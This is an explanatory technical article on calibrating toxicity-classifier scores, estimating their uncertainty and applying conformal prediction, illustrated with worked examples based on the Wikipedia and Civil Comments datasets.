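# Conformal prediction and calibrated confidence in toxicity detection

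## Toxicity scores and what it means for them to be calibrated

Toxicity detection is the automatic search for comments that people are likely to judge rude, abusive or hateful. The usual tool is a toxicity classifier, a model that takes a text and returns a score between 0 and 1. News sites, forums and social networks rely on such scores because they receive far more comments than their staff can read. The best-known classifier is Perspective API, from Google's Jigsaw unit. Yue (2026) reports in *"You" Is Not Toxic* that it stopped admitting new users in February 2026 and shuts down at the end of the year. Researchers are turning to large language models in its place.

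People often read a toxicity score as a probability, so that 0.8 means an 80% chance that the comment is toxic. A classifier is calibrated if about 80% of the comments it scores at 0.8 are toxic, and likewise for other scores. Many classifiers are not calibrated, and a site that treats their scores as probabilities can remove comments it meant to keep. Some methods correct the scores, while conformal prediction replaces the single score with a set of labels that contains the true one at a chosen rate. All of these methods use the classifier's scores and human-labeled comments.

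### From a comment to a score

Most of a modern classifier is a text encoder, a neural network such as Google's BERT, which its developers first trained on large amounts of ordinary text. The encoder splits a comment into words and pieces of words and turns each piece into a list of numbers. It then adjusts each list according to the pieces around it, so that "kill" gets different numbers in "kill the process" and in a threat. One list, h, summarises the whole comment. A small final layer multiplies each number in h by a weight and adds up the results:

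z = w·h + b

The sum z is the logit, and it can be any number, positive or negative. The sigmoid function squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A logit of 0 gives a score of 0.5, a logit of 2 gives 0.88 and a logit of −3 gives 0.05.

During training, developers adjust the weights to lower a loss, usually the cross-entropy, which is −log p for a toxic comment and −log(1 − p) for a non-toxic one. On average, this loss is lowest when p equals the true chance that the comment is toxic, which gives some reason to expect calibrated scores. But a large network can fit its training comments almost perfectly. After that, larger logits still lower the training loss, so training pushes the scores closer to 0 and 1 than the network's accuracy on new comments justifies. *Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation* (Kivlichan, Lin and colleagues,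 2021) reports this overconfidence in BERT classifiers trained with cross-entropy on Wikipedia comments.

A site needs a rule to turn toxicity scores into moderation decisions. The simplest rule is to remove everything that scores above a single threshold. Another common design uses two thresholds. For example, the site keeps everything below 0.2, removes everything above 0.8 and refers the rest to a person. Villate-Castillo, Del Ser and Sanz (2024), in *A Collaborative Content Moderation Framework for Toxicity Detection*, call moderation "automatic" when the software works alone and "collaborative" when software and moderators share the decisions.

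Moderators' time is limited, so a collaborative system also needs a queue. Kivlichan and colleagues compare two ways of ordering it, by highest toxicity score or by greatest uncertainty. They measure uncertainty as p(1 − p), which peaks at a score of 0.5. A comment scored 0.97 is near the front of the queue when sorted by toxicity and far down it when sorted by uncertainty.

Scores that rank comments correctly are enough to sort them by toxicity, but not to choose a removal threshold by weighing the harm of each kind of error. If a site considers wrongly removing a comment four times as bad as leaving a toxic one up, removal is the better choice when 4(1 − p) < p, where p is the probability that the comment is toxic. This holds when p is above 0.8. The site can use a score of 0.8 as its threshold only if comments with that score are toxic about 80% of the time.

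The alternative is to set the threshold from data and ignore the score's face value. *Ex Machina* (Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon, 2016), a study of personal attacks on Wikipedia, chose the threshold at which false alarms and misses were equal in number, so that the classifier flagged the same share of comments as human annotators did. At that threshold, 0.425, the annotators considered 63% of the flagged comments to be attacks, and the classifier caught 63% of all attacks.

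### The two main datasets

*Ex Machina* also introduced the older of the two datasets that much of this research uses. Wulczyn and colleagues extracted 63 million comments, written between 2004 and 2015, from English Wikipedia's talk pages, the discussion pages attached to every article and user page. They then paid crowd workers to judge whether comments contained a personal attack, with at least ten workers for each comment judged.

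Attacks were rare. In a random sample of 37,611 comments, a majority of annotators saw an attack in 0.9%, or roughly 340. That is very few examples to train on, and a model that labelled everything harmless would be right 99% of the time. So the researchers added 78,126 comments by users whom Wikipedia had blocked for personal attacks, taken from around the time of each block. Attacks made up 16.9% of the added comments and 11.7% of the combined set.

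A companion set has labels for toxicity in general. *Deep Learning for User Comment Moderation* (2017) gives its size as 159,686 comments, 10% of them toxic, and describes that share as an artificial ratio. Kivlichan and colleagues use a larger release of 223,549 comments, 9.6% of them toxic. According to the catalogue of the software library TensorFlow, a comment in this release counts as toxic if the majority of its annotators said so. *Towards non-toxic landscapes* (2019) instead uses the original five-step scale, from "very toxic" to "very healthy", and counts a comment as toxic if it has more than two toxic votes and more toxic votes than healthy ones. A comment with three toxic votes, five neutral and two healthy is toxic by this rule but not by a simple majority.

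The newer dataset comes from Civil Comments, a commenting plugin that ran on about 50 English-language news sites from 2015 to 2017 and made its archive public when it closed. Jigsaw collected the toxicity labels. In *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019) define toxicity as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable content that would make someone want to leave a conversation. Raters chose between "Very Toxic", "Toxic", "Hard to Say" and "Not Toxic". The full release has 1,999,514 comments, and TensorFlow's copy stores the fraction of raters who found each one toxic. According to VentureBeat's *Jigsaw releases data set to spur development of AI*, almost 9,000 people rated the comments, typically with 3 to 10 raters per comment. Yue finds that 66% of the comments have exactly four raters. Raters saw each comment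 alone, without the comment it replied to.

Researchers turn these fractions into yes-or-no labels by picking a cut-off, and the prevalence of toxicity depends heavily on which one they pick. Yue counts a comment as toxic if at least half its raters call it toxic, which gives 7.6% in the corpus's reply threads. Borkan and colleagues report that 8.00% of 1,804,875 comments are toxic, or about 144,000. Kivlichan and colleagues find only 50,350 toxic comments (2.5%) in a slightly larger release, so their cut-off can't be the same as Borkan's.

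The number of raters also affects the label. If 40% of people would find a comment toxic and raters vote independently, four raters using the "at least half" rule will label it toxic 52% of the time. Ten raters using a strict majority will do so only 17% of the time.

What a toxicity score estimates depends on the labels used to train the model. When Wulczyn and colleagues trained models on majority labels, the score estimated the probability that most annotators would see an attack. When they trained on the share of votes, so that seven votes out of ten became 0.7, the score estimated that share. Training on shares also gave slightly better predictions of the majority label. The two quantities can differ substantially. If 70% of people object to a comment, a strict majority of ten raters will object to it about 85% of the time. A score of 0.7 is then correct as a vote share but too low as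 the probability that the majority label is toxic.

### Ten comments, three measures

Write s(X) for the score of a comment X, and let Y be 1 if its label is toxic and 0 if not. The scores are calibrated if, for every value p that the classifier produces,

P(Y = 1 | s(X) = p) = p

Calibration is a property of a classifier's scores over a group of comments, since a single comment has one label and no frequency to compare with its score. It also depends on the population of comments and the labelling rule, so a calibrated classifier can become miscalibrated when either changes.

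The reliability table below groups ten comments, three of them toxic, into bins by score. It compares each bin's average score with the share of its comments that are toxic. The scores of toxic comments are in bold.

| Bin | Scores | Average score | Share toxic | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.2 | 0.02, 0.05, 0.05, 0.08 | 0.05 | 0 of 4 (0.00) | 0.05 |
| 0.2 to 0.8 | 0.30, **0.35**, 0.55 | 0.40 | 1 of 3 (0.33) | 0.07 |
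| above 0.8 | 0.85, **0.90**, **0.95** | 0.90 | 2 of 3 (0.67) | 0.23 |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average of the gaps, weighted by the share of comments in each bin: 0.4 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.07 + 0.3 × 0.23 = 0.11. On average, the scores differ from the observed frequencies by 11 percentage points, and here they are too high in every bin.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between each comment's score and its label, so it doesn't require bins. The comment scored 0.02 adds 0.02² = 0.0004 to the total, and the toxic comment scored 0.35 adds 0.65² = 0.4225. The average over all the comments is 0.156, and almost half of the total comes from the harmless comment scored 0.85. Lower is better for both measures.

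The ECE depends on how the comments are binned. With ten bins of one comment each, the same scores would have an ECE of 0.27, because a single comment is always either 0% or 100% toxic. Bins with few comments also give weak evidence about calibration. Even if the three highest scores were perfectly calibrated, at least one of those comments would be harmless 27% of the time, so the gap of 0.23 could easily be due to chance. In real data, most scores are near 0, so the highest bins, where removals happen, hold few comments and have little weight in the ECE.

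The ECE has two versions. The one above compares toxicity scores with the share of toxic comments. Kivlichan and colleagues instead compare the classifier's confidence, which is the probability it assigns to the label it predicts, with the share of predictions that are correct. A comment scored 0.05 then counts as a "non-toxic" prediction with confidence 0.95. For the ten comments, with one bin for confidence below 0.75 and one for the rest, this version of the ECE is 0.14. By comparison, their plain BERT classifier had an ECE of about 0.025 on Wikipedia comments.

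Neither version measures how well the classifier separates toxic comments from harmless ones. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which requires no threshold. Borkan and colleagues explain it as the probability that a randomly chosen toxic comment gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. The ten comments form 21 toxic–harmless pairs, and the toxic comment scores higher in 19 of them, so the AUROC is 19/21, or about 0.90.

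Two other hypothetical classifiers score the same ten comments. The first gives 0.99 to the three toxic comments and 0.90 to the seven harmless ones. The second gives every comment 0.3, the share of comments that are toxic.

| Classifier | AUROC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The scores in the reliability table | 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.156 |
| 0.99 if toxic, 0.90 if harmless | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.567 |
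| 0.3 for everything | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.210 |

The inflated classifier ranks the comments perfectly, and a threshold of 0.95 would separate the toxic comments from the non-toxic ones without error. But none of the comments scored 0.90 is toxic, and a site that removed everything above 0.8 would delete all ten. The AUROC doesn't measure this problem because it depends only on the order of the scores.

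The constant classifier, by contrast, is perfectly calibrated, since it scores every comment 0.3 and 30% of them are toxic. But it is useless for moderation because it gives an insult and a thank-you note the same score. Judged on ECE alone, it would be the best of the three.

The Brier score catches both failures, which makes it the better single summary. For scores that take a few distinct values, it splits exactly into three terms:

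Brier score = miscalibration − resolution + π(1 − π)

Miscalibration is the average squared gap between score and observed frequency. Resolution is the average squared distance between the observed frequency at each score and the overall prevalence π, so it grows as the classifier better separates the classes. The inflated classifier has a miscalibration of 0.567 and the best possible resolution, 0.21. The constant classifier has zero for both, so its Brier score equals the last term, 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. This term depends only on the data and shrinks as toxic comments become rarer, which makes Brier scores hard to compare across datasets with different prevalence.

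### Disagreement and unfamiliar text

A calibrated score of 0.5 can come from either data uncertainty or model uncertainty, a distinction Kivlichan and colleagues make (other authors call them "aleatoric" and "epistemic" uncertainty).

Data uncertainty is uncertainty about the label. Raters interpret a comment or the instructions differently, so the comment could have received either label. This is normal for toxicity. In *Designing toxic content classification for a diversity of perspectives*, participants disagreed in some form on 85% of the comments. Wulczyn and colleagues measured agreement among their annotators at 0.45 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. A majority vote hides this disagreement because six votes out of ten and ten out of ten produce the same label.

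Model uncertainty comes from gaps in the training data. Kivlichan and colleagues give new words and misspellings as examples. Human readers may all agree that a new word is an insult, while the classifier has no examples of it to base a score on. More data can reduce this uncertainty, and so can averaging over several models, as *Uncertainty Estimation for the Open-Set Text Classification systems* (2026) notes.

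Researchers usually call data uncertainty irreducible, which seems right as long as the text and the question stay fixed. Another million training comments won't make people agree about a sarcastic remark, but showing raters the comment it replied to might. Villate-Castillo and colleagues point out that careless annotation and missing information also produce disagreement, so a split vote isn't always a difference of opinion. They relay a recommendation of at least 12 to 15 annotators per text, far more than the four usual in Civil Comments.

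A single score can't separate the two kinds of uncertainty. Suppose a developer trains the same classifier ten times from different random starting points. All ten versions give a sarcastic remark that divides readers a score of about 0.5. On a comment full of new slang, five versions give 0.05 and five give 0.95. The average is about 0.5 for both comments, and only the spread differs. The distinction matters to a moderation team because a moderator who knows the slang can settle the second comment at once, while a moderator's verdict on the sarcastic remark is one more opinion.

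### Three ways the data can change

Calibration on one set of comments carries over to new ones if both come from the same distribution. In *A Survey of Text Classification Under Class Distribution Shift*, Costache, Gheorghe and colleagues (2025) call this the basic assumption of machine learning and note that text naturally violates it because people always find new topics to discuss, such as COVID-19 after the outbreak. Any difference between the data used to develop a system and the data it receives in use is a distribution shift, and the standard types differ in which parts of the distribution stay the same.

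Under covariate shift, the mix of texts changes but the chance that a given text is toxic does not. For example, users who learn that a filter catches "idiot" start to write "id1ot". Readers judge the new spelling the same way as the old one, but the classifier's training data may contain no examples of it.

Under label shift, the prevalence of toxic comments changes, but toxic comments still look like the old toxic comments and harmless ones like the old harmless ones. In the Wikipedia data, 11.7% of comments in the combined sample are attacks, compared with 0.9% on ordinary talk pages. If a classifier calibrated on the combined sample were applied to ordinary talk pages, and only the prevalence differed, a score of 0.8 would correspond to a true probability of about 0.22 by Bayes' rule. The ranking of the comments would stay the same. The example is idealised, since comments from around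 a block probably differ in wording too.

Concept shift is a change in how the same text is judged. For example, a gaming forum might treat "you're trash" as banter until new owners adopt stricter rules that make it a violation. A new labelling procedure can have the same effect without any change in people's opinions, as with the comment that 40% of people find toxic.

Real changes tend to combine all three. Kivlichan and colleagues built a benchmark in which classifiers train on Wikipedia comments and then score Civil Comments. The two datasets differ in topics and prevalence of toxicity, and in who the raters were, how many there were and what instructions they had. A site can notice new words and topics from the texts themselves, without labelling anything, but it can only detect a change in how people judge the same words by asking people again.

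## Ways to estimate a text classifier's uncertainty

The uncertainty estimates that take the least computation use only the classifier's score, p. Researchers often use one minus the confidence, which they call the softmax response. Two alternatives are the entropy, −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p), and the product p(1 − p), which Kivlichan and colleagues use to order their review queue. With only two labels, all three are highest at a score of 0.5 and fall steadily as the score approaches 0 or 1, so they rank comments identically.

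These measures mainly capture data uncertainty. A classifier trained on many sarcastic comments with split votes will tend to score similar comments near 0.5. The measures are worse at detecting unfamiliar text, because the logit, w·h + b, depends only on which side of the class boundary a comment falls and how far from it, not on whether any training comment had a similar h. A comment in new slang can therefore land far from the boundary by chance and get a score of 0.99.

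### Correcting the scores on held-out comments

Some methods leave the classifier unchanged and use a function to bring its scores closer to the observed frequencies. Developers fit this function on labelled comments that they kept out of training, because the classifier's high confidence looks justified on the comments it was trained on.

The most popular of these methods is temperature scaling, which Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found to be often the most effective. It divides every logit by the same positive number T, the temperature:

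q = 1 / (1 + e^(−z/T))

A temperature above 1 moves the scores toward 0.5, and one below 1 moves them toward 0 or 1. The developer chooses the temperature that gives the lowest cross-entropy on the held-out comments.

Suppose a classifier produces only four different logits, and a developer has 100 held-out comments for each.

| Logit | Original score | Toxic comments out of 100 | Score with T = 2 |
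|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.02 | 12 | 0.12 |
| −2 | 0.12 | 27 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 73 | 0.73 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 88 | 0.88 |

The original scores are too extreme. The average cross-entropy is 0.583 at a temperature of T = 1, which leaves the scores unchanged, 0.475 at T = 2 and 0.494 at T = 3. It is lowest very close to T = 2, and this temperature reduces the ECE on these comments from 0.13 to almost zero. Real data won't fit this well, because a single temperature has to correct every score.

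In *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, Mattei and Loureiro (2026) prove that there is a single best temperature T as long as the classifier gets at least one held-out comment wrong. If it gets them all right, which can easily happen with a small held-out set, the cross-entropy keeps falling as T approaches 0. The rescaled scores then end up at 0 and 1, which makes overconfidence worse. One remedy they give is to rule out temperatures below 1.

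Temperature scaling divides the logits by a positive number, which changes neither their signs nor their order. It therefore keeps every predicted label and the whole ranking of comments, so it can't help a site pick better comments for review. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) fitted one temperature for each of six language models that decide whether to flag a text. This made the expected calibration error (ECE) 2.8 to 6 times smaller but left each model's confidence ranking of the texts unchanged.

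Temperature scaling also can't correct scores that are too high across the board. With T = 2, a score of 0.05 rises to 0.19, which is the wrong direction if fewer than 5% of such comments are toxic. Platt scaling adds a second parameter that shifts all the logits:

q = 1 / (1 + e^(−(az + b)))

A negative b lowers every score and raises the logit needed to reach 0.5, so Platt scaling can change both the predicted labels and which comments count as most uncertain. With a = 1 and b = −2, a comment with a logit of 2 drops from 0.88 to 0.5 and moves to the front of an uncertainty queue. Both methods apply one curve to all comments, so neither can fix miscalibration that affects only comments about certain groups. *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention* (2026) documents this failure for temperature scaling.

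Isotonic regression makes fewer assumptions about the shape of the correction. It fits the non-decreasing step function with the smallest squared error. It sorts the held-out comments by score, then averages neighbouring labels wherever they go down as the scores go up. In the ten-comment example from the previous section, the five lowest-scoring comments are harmless and get 0. The next three, with scores of 0.35, 0.55 and 0.85, are toxic, harmless and harmless, so they all get 1/3. The top two are toxic and get 1.

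Two comments are too few to justify a probability of 1, and isotonic regression needs far more data. The tutorial *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Engineering Design and Health Prognostics* (2023) reports that the held-out set for Platt scaling and isotonic regression is usually 20–50% of the size of the training set.

A large dataset doesn't guarantee good recalibration. Yadav (2026), in *Two Uncertainties Are Not One*, tested a cheap commercial model, anonymised as "System One", on 142,658 comments from Civil Comments. When the model scored a comment 0.97, only 49% of raters on average had called it toxic. Isotonic regression reduced the ECE on a random sample of comments from 0.33 to 0.13. The ECE should fall close to zero when the fitting and test comments come from the same population, so the remaining error may be due to the makeup of the dataset, to which Yadav added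 extra contested comments.

### Averaging several predictions

A second approach is to score each comment several times with slightly different models. Many networks are already trained with dropout, which switches off a random share of the hidden units at each training step so that the network doesn't come to rely on a few of them. Developers normally turn dropout off after training. Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on and scores the same comment M times, each time with different units switched off.

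A deep ensemble instead consists of M networks that developers train separately from different random starting points. Kivlichan and colleagues use ten dropout samples for the first method and ten BERT models for the second. Either way, the final score is the average:

p̄ = (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_M) / M

For two labels, the total uncertainty splits exactly into two parts:

p̄(1 − p̄) = average of pₘ(1 − pₘ) + variance of pₘ

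The first part is the uncertainty within each version of the model and represents data uncertainty. The second is the disagreement between versions and represents model uncertainty. The table applies the formula to three invented comments.

| Comment | Five scores | Average | Total | Data part | Model part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcastic remark | 0.48, 0.55, 0.50, 0.45, 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.249 | 0.001 |
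| New slang | 0.05, 0.95, 0.90, 0.10, 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.105 | 0.145 |
| Misspelled threat | 0.99, 0.97, 0.60, 0.95, 0.34 | 0.77 | 0.177 | 0.110 | 0.067 |

As in the previous section, only the spread of the scores separates the sarcastic remark from the slang. The misspelled threat shows how averaging can reduce overconfidence. Three of the five versions score it at 0.95 or higher, so a site that used one of those alone, with a removal threshold of 0.8, would remove it. The average is below that threshold, so a site that used the average would send the comment to a person.

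The split is less reliable when the versions are too similar. They all have the same training data, so they can all make the same mistake with high confidence, and the variance is then close to zero. Dropout versions also share their weights, which probably makes them more alike than separately trained networks. *Torch-Uncertainty* (2025) compared ensembles and dropout on the sentiment of movie reviews. Ensembles did best overall, while dropout improved only the detection of texts from other sources.

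### Measuring distance from the training data

Density methods address unfamiliar text directly. They compare a comment's h, the list of numbers that summarises it, with those of the training comments. The best known uses the Mahalanobis distance. For each class c, it computes the average μ_c of the training comments' lists, and it describes how the lists vary around these averages with a single matrix Σ. The uncertainty of a comment is its squared distance to the nearest class average:

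d = min over c of (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c)

The matrix gives less weight to deviations in directions where training comments vary a lot. Suppose h has two uncorrelated numbers, with standard deviations of 1 and 4. A comment that differs from the average by 4 in only the first number gets d = 16, but one that differs by 4 in only the second gets d = 1.

Two variants change how the method models the training data. Robust density estimation fits a separate matrix for each class and limits the influence of outliers. Deep deterministic uncertainty (DDU) fits one bell-shaped distribution per class, sums them weighted by class size, and treats comments in low-density regions as uncertain.

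Distance-based estimates assume that the network places unfamiliar comments far from familiar ones. But a network may discard information that didn't help it classify its training comments, and so place a new kind of insult close to ordinary remarks. Spectral normalization reduces this risk by limiting how much a layer can stretch distances. In networks whose layers also add their unchanged input to their output, this limit keeps texts that start far apart from ending up in the same place.

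The spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process (SNGP), another of the methods that Kivlichan and colleagues test, combines this with a different final layer. The new layer gives each comment a logit z and also a variance v, which is small near the training comments and grows with distance from them. The score becomes:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z/√(1 + πv/8)))

A comment with a logit of 3 scores 0.95 if its variance v is 0 but 0.79 if v is 10. In effect, each comment has its own temperature, so SNGP can change the ranking of comments, which ordinary temperature scaling can't do. SNGP also captures both kinds of uncertainty, since an ambiguous comment has a logit near 0 and an unfamiliar one has a large variance.

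The methods differ greatly in cost.

| Method | Extra cost | Uncertainty it mainly captures |
|---|---|---|
| Raw probability | None | Data |
| Temperature scaling, Platt scaling, isotonic regression | Held-out labels, almost no computing | Data, on a corrected scale |
| Monte Carlo dropout | M passes per comment | Both |
| Deep ensemble | M networks to train, store and run | Both |
| SNGP | A modified network, one pass | Both |
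| Density methods | Statistics of the training data, one pass | Model |

In *To Predict or Not to Predict?*, Khallaf and Sharoff (2026) timed several ways to estimate uncertainty on a multilingual version of BERT. For one test set, getting the raw probabilities took about 1.6 seconds, computing the Mahalanobis distance took 5.8 seconds, and running 20 dropout passes took 21.1 seconds.

### Risk-coverage curves

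Researchers use a risk-coverage curve to check whether the comments a classifier is uncertain about are the ones it gets wrong, which calibration measures don't show. They sort the comments by the classifier's confidence, highest first, and let it decide only the first part of the list. Coverage is the share of comments the classifier decides, and risk is its error rate on them.

With a threshold of 0.5, the classifier mislabels three of the ten comments from the previous section: the toxic comment that scored 0.35 and the two harmless comments that scored 0.55 and 0.85.

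| Coverage | Comments decided | Errors | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 6 | 0 | 0.00 |
| 70% | 7 | 1 | 0.14 |
| 80% | 8 | 1 | 0.13 |
| 90% | 9 | 2 | 0.22 |
| 100% | 10 | 3 | 0.30 |

The area under the curve summarises it in one number, and lower is better. Here the area, calculated as the average risk over coverages of 10%, 20% and so on up to 100%, is 0.079. A random order would give 0.30 on average, and an ideal order, with all three errors ranked last, would give 0.065. Some researchers rescale the area so that 0 is a random order and 1 is the ideal one, which gives 0.94 here. Rescaling matters when comparing classifiers, because a more accurate classifier has a smaller area even if its confidence scores separate errors from correct predictions no better.

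The curve does not account for what happens to the comments sent to moderators. Kivlichan and colleagues include them by assuming that moderators are always right. If moderators review a share α of the comments, the accuracy of the whole system is the classifier's accuracy plus α times the share of reviewed comments that the classifier got wrong. For the ten comments, reviewing the three least certain catches two errors, so accuracy rises from 0.7 to 0.7 + 0.3 × 2/3 = 0.9.

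*Conformal Prediction for Natural Language Processing* (Campos, Farinhas and colleagues, 2024) defines coverage as the probability that a prediction set contains the true label. On a risk-coverage curve, coverage is instead the share of comments the classifier decides. A system that answers "toxic or non-toxic" for every comment has 100% conformal coverage but zero coverage on the curve, because it decides nothing. A classifier that decides every comment and gets 30% wrong has 100% coverage on the curve, but its one-label sets have only 70% conformal coverage.

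### Combining ambiguity and unfamiliarity

Density methods have a serious weakness in toxicity detection. For example, the training data may contain many sarcastic remarks of a kind that raters often disagree about, some labeled toxic and some not. A new remark of that kind is close to the training data, so a density method assigns it low uncertainty even though the classifier is likely to get it wrong.

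Vazhentsev, Kuzmin and colleagues (2023), in *Hybrid Uncertainty Quantification for Selective Text Classification in Ambiguous Tasks*, designed a method that uses both signals. Since distances and probabilities are on different scales, the method replaces them with ranks, where a higher rank means more uncertainty. It then treats three groups of comments differently:

- If a comment is familiar and the classifier is fairly confident, its uncertainty is its softmax-response rank among familiar comments only.
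- If a comment is familiar but ambiguous, its uncertainty is its softmax-response rank among all comments.
- If a comment is unfamiliar, its uncertainty is (1 − α) times its distance rank plus α times its softmax-response rank, both among all comments.

The method ranks familiar comments that the classifier labels confidently within a smaller group, so they get lower numbers and move toward the back of the review queue. An unfamiliar comment that ranks 900th by distance and 300th by softmax response gets a combined rank of 600 when α is 0.5. The researchers chose α and the two cut-offs by minimising the area under the risk-coverage curve on a fifth of the training data.

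They tested the method with two networks, BERT and the similar ELECTRA, on eight datasets. Five concern toxicity: ParaDetox, the Wikipedia comments, a set of tweets, and two collections of mostly implicit hate speech, ToxiGen and ImplicitHate. The other three cover newsgroup topics, movie reviews and Amazon product reviews. The table gives the areas for ELECTRA on the toxicity datasets, averaged over five training runs. The areas are sums that depend on the size of the test set, so only numbers in the same row are comparable.

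| Dataset | Softmax response | Mahalanobis distance | Hybrid of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| ParaDetox | 27.2 | 11.8 | 11.3 |
| ToxiGen | 71.0 | 66.2 | 63.7 |
| Wikipedia comments | 112.1 | 101.0 | 95.1 |
| Tweets | 887.1 | 912.9 | 878.3 |
| ImplicitHate | 380.2 | 386.1 | 386.0 |

The hybrid is best on four of the five datasets, but some of its margins are small compared with the variation between training runs. On the Wikipedia comments, its area is 6 smaller than the distance's, while the standard deviation is 11 for the hybrid and 19 for the distance. The hybrid more dependably stays close to the better of its two components, either of which can fail badly alone. On ParaDetox, the softmax response has more than twice the area of the distance. On the Amazon reviews, the distance has an area of 4,693, a third larger than the softmax response's 3,529, and the hybrid has 3,551.

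The comparison also included deep ensembles and SelectiveNet, a network with an extra output that learns when to abstain. Hybrids were usually the best method or second only to the ensemble, and they beat the ensemble on ParaDetox, the newsgroups and the movie reviews. On ImplicitHate and Amazon, only the ensemble clearly improved on the softmax response, and SelectiveNet did not clearly improve on it for any dataset. The ensemble increased computation by 400% and hybrids by less than 5%, so hybrids are more practical for a site that scores millions of comments.

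The hybrid helped least where the test texts differed from the training texts. Vazhentsev and colleagues say this is because most errors there involve unfamiliar texts, which density methods already handle well. This explanation doesn't fit the Amazon results, where the test texts differ the most and density methods do far worse than the softmax response. Those errors seem more likely to come from confusion between neighbouring star ratings. The best α for Amazon was 0.9, so the hybrid relied almost entirely on the softmax response.

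### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Newer studies don't support a fixed ranking of the methods. None of those below repeats the 2023 comparison of dropout, ensembles and density methods on toxicity data, so some of the evidence comes from related tasks.

Some of the same researchers tested an updated hybrid on medical and mental-health texts in *Uncertainty-aware abstention in medical diagnosis based on medical texts* (Vazhentsev, Sviridov and colleagues, 2025). They report rescaled areas for the half of the curve where the system abstains least, and higher is better. For predicting deaths in hospital, dropout scored highest at 0.49, compared with 0.47 for the best hybrids and 0.38 for the softmax response. For diagnoses from outpatient visits, a hybrid scored highest at 0.47, and the Mahalanobis distance did slightly worse than chance. The dataset most similar to online comments contains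 social media posts that may show signs of depression. The best hybrid scored 0.24 there and the softmax response 0.01, but each had a standard deviation of about 0.2, so this is weak evidence of a difference.

Khallaf and Sharoff compared nine methods of estimating uncertainty when classifying sentences as simple or complex, a distinction that, like toxicity, has no sharp boundary. No method was clearly best on data from the training source. There, using the raw probability as the confidence score, which requires no extra computation, and abstaining on the least confident 10% of sentences raised the F1 score, a measure that balances false alarms and misses, from 0.81 to 0.85. Dropout performed better on texts from other sources.

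Recent work on toxicity and hate speech has mostly tested whether a model's uncertainty predicts disagreement between human raters. Yadav compared how well different uncertainty measures identify the quarter of comments with the most disagreement. System One's confidence had an AUROC of 0.46, slightly worse than chance, while the confidence of a simple classifier based on word counts reached 0.70. Yadav then asked System One six narrower questions about each comment, such as whether it contained a threat or an insult, and averaged the entropy of the answers. This average reached 0.75, the best result on the full dataset. The method didn't help specialised toxicity classifiers, whose own confidence predicted disagreement better.

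The narrower questions were also worse than System One's own confidence for choosing which comments to escalate when Yadav assigned penalties to wrong removals, missed toxic comments and human reviews. Raters can disagree about a comment even when the automatic decision doesn't carry an especially high penalty, so the best measure of uncertainty depends on what the site wants its reviewers to do.

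Wawer and Chudziak (2026), in *Knowing When to Escalate*, ran a similar test on 1,000 texts from a hate speech dataset. They gave five copies of a language model different instructions, for example to prioritise free expression or protection from harm. The entropy of the copies' votes predicted high disagreement between human annotators with an AUROC of 0.66, compared with 0.61 for a single model's stated confidence. Combining the entropy with a comparison of the copies' reasons raised the AUROC to 0.72, which still leaves many divisive texts unflagged.

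Better uncertainty estimates don't necessarily make a classifier more accurate either. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) describes a BERT model with a separate output for each annotator, tested on texts near the line between hateful and merely offensive. When it misclassified these texts, its average confidence was 0.495, compared with 0.710 for a model trained on majority labels. Lower confidence doesn't correct these errors, so it is useful only if the site sends such texts to a person.

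## How conformal prediction works on a toxicity classifier

Conformal prediction guarantees a maximum error rate, whereas ranking comments by these uncertainty estimates doesn't tell a site how many mistakes it will make above a given cut-off. It takes the scores of any classifier and returns a prediction set for each comment, which can be "toxic", "non-toxic", both labels or neither. The site chooses an error rate α, such as 10%, and the sets contain the true label at least 90% of the time, even if the classifier is poor.

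Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and their collaborators developed conformal prediction in the late 1990s. Their original version retrains the model for every possible label of every new comment, which is far too slow for a network like BERT. Angelopoulos and Bates (2022), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe split conformal prediction, the version most people now use. It trains the model once and then needs only some labelled comments the model has not seen.

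### From scores to prediction sets

The method needs a nonconformity score, which measures how badly a label fits a comment. This is usually one minus the probability that the classifier gives the label. If a comment has a toxicity score of 0.80, the label "toxic" has a nonconformity score of 0.20 and "non-toxic" has one of 0.80.

The algorithm has three steps:

1. Compute the nonconformity score of the true label for each of the n calibration comments.
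2. Multiply n + 1 by 1 − α and round up to get a whole number k. The threshold q is the k-th smallest of the n scores.
3. For a new comment, keep every label with a nonconformity score of at most q, which means a probability of at least 1 − q.

Suppose a site has 19 calibration comments with these nonconformity scores, in order:

0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04, 0.05, 0.06, 0.07, 0.08, 0.10, 0.12, 0.15, 0.18, 0.22, 0.27, 0.33, 0.41, 0.48, 0.62, 0.91

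The last one might be a toxic comment that the classifier scored 0.09. For an error rate of 10%, k is 20 × 0.9 = 18, so the threshold is the 18th smallest score, 0.62. The site keeps every label with a probability of at least 0.38. A comment scored 0.55 gets both labels, because their probabilities are 0.55 and 0.45. A comment scored 0.80 gets only "toxic", because "non-toxic" has a probability of 0.20.

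Other error rates give other thresholds and other sets.

| Target coverage | Threshold q | Lowest probability kept | Comment scored 0.55 | Comment scored 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.41 | 0.59 | neither | toxic |
| 85% | 0.48 | 0.52 | toxic | toxic |
| 90% | 0.62 | 0.38 | both | toxic |
| 95% | 0.91 | 0.09 | both | both |

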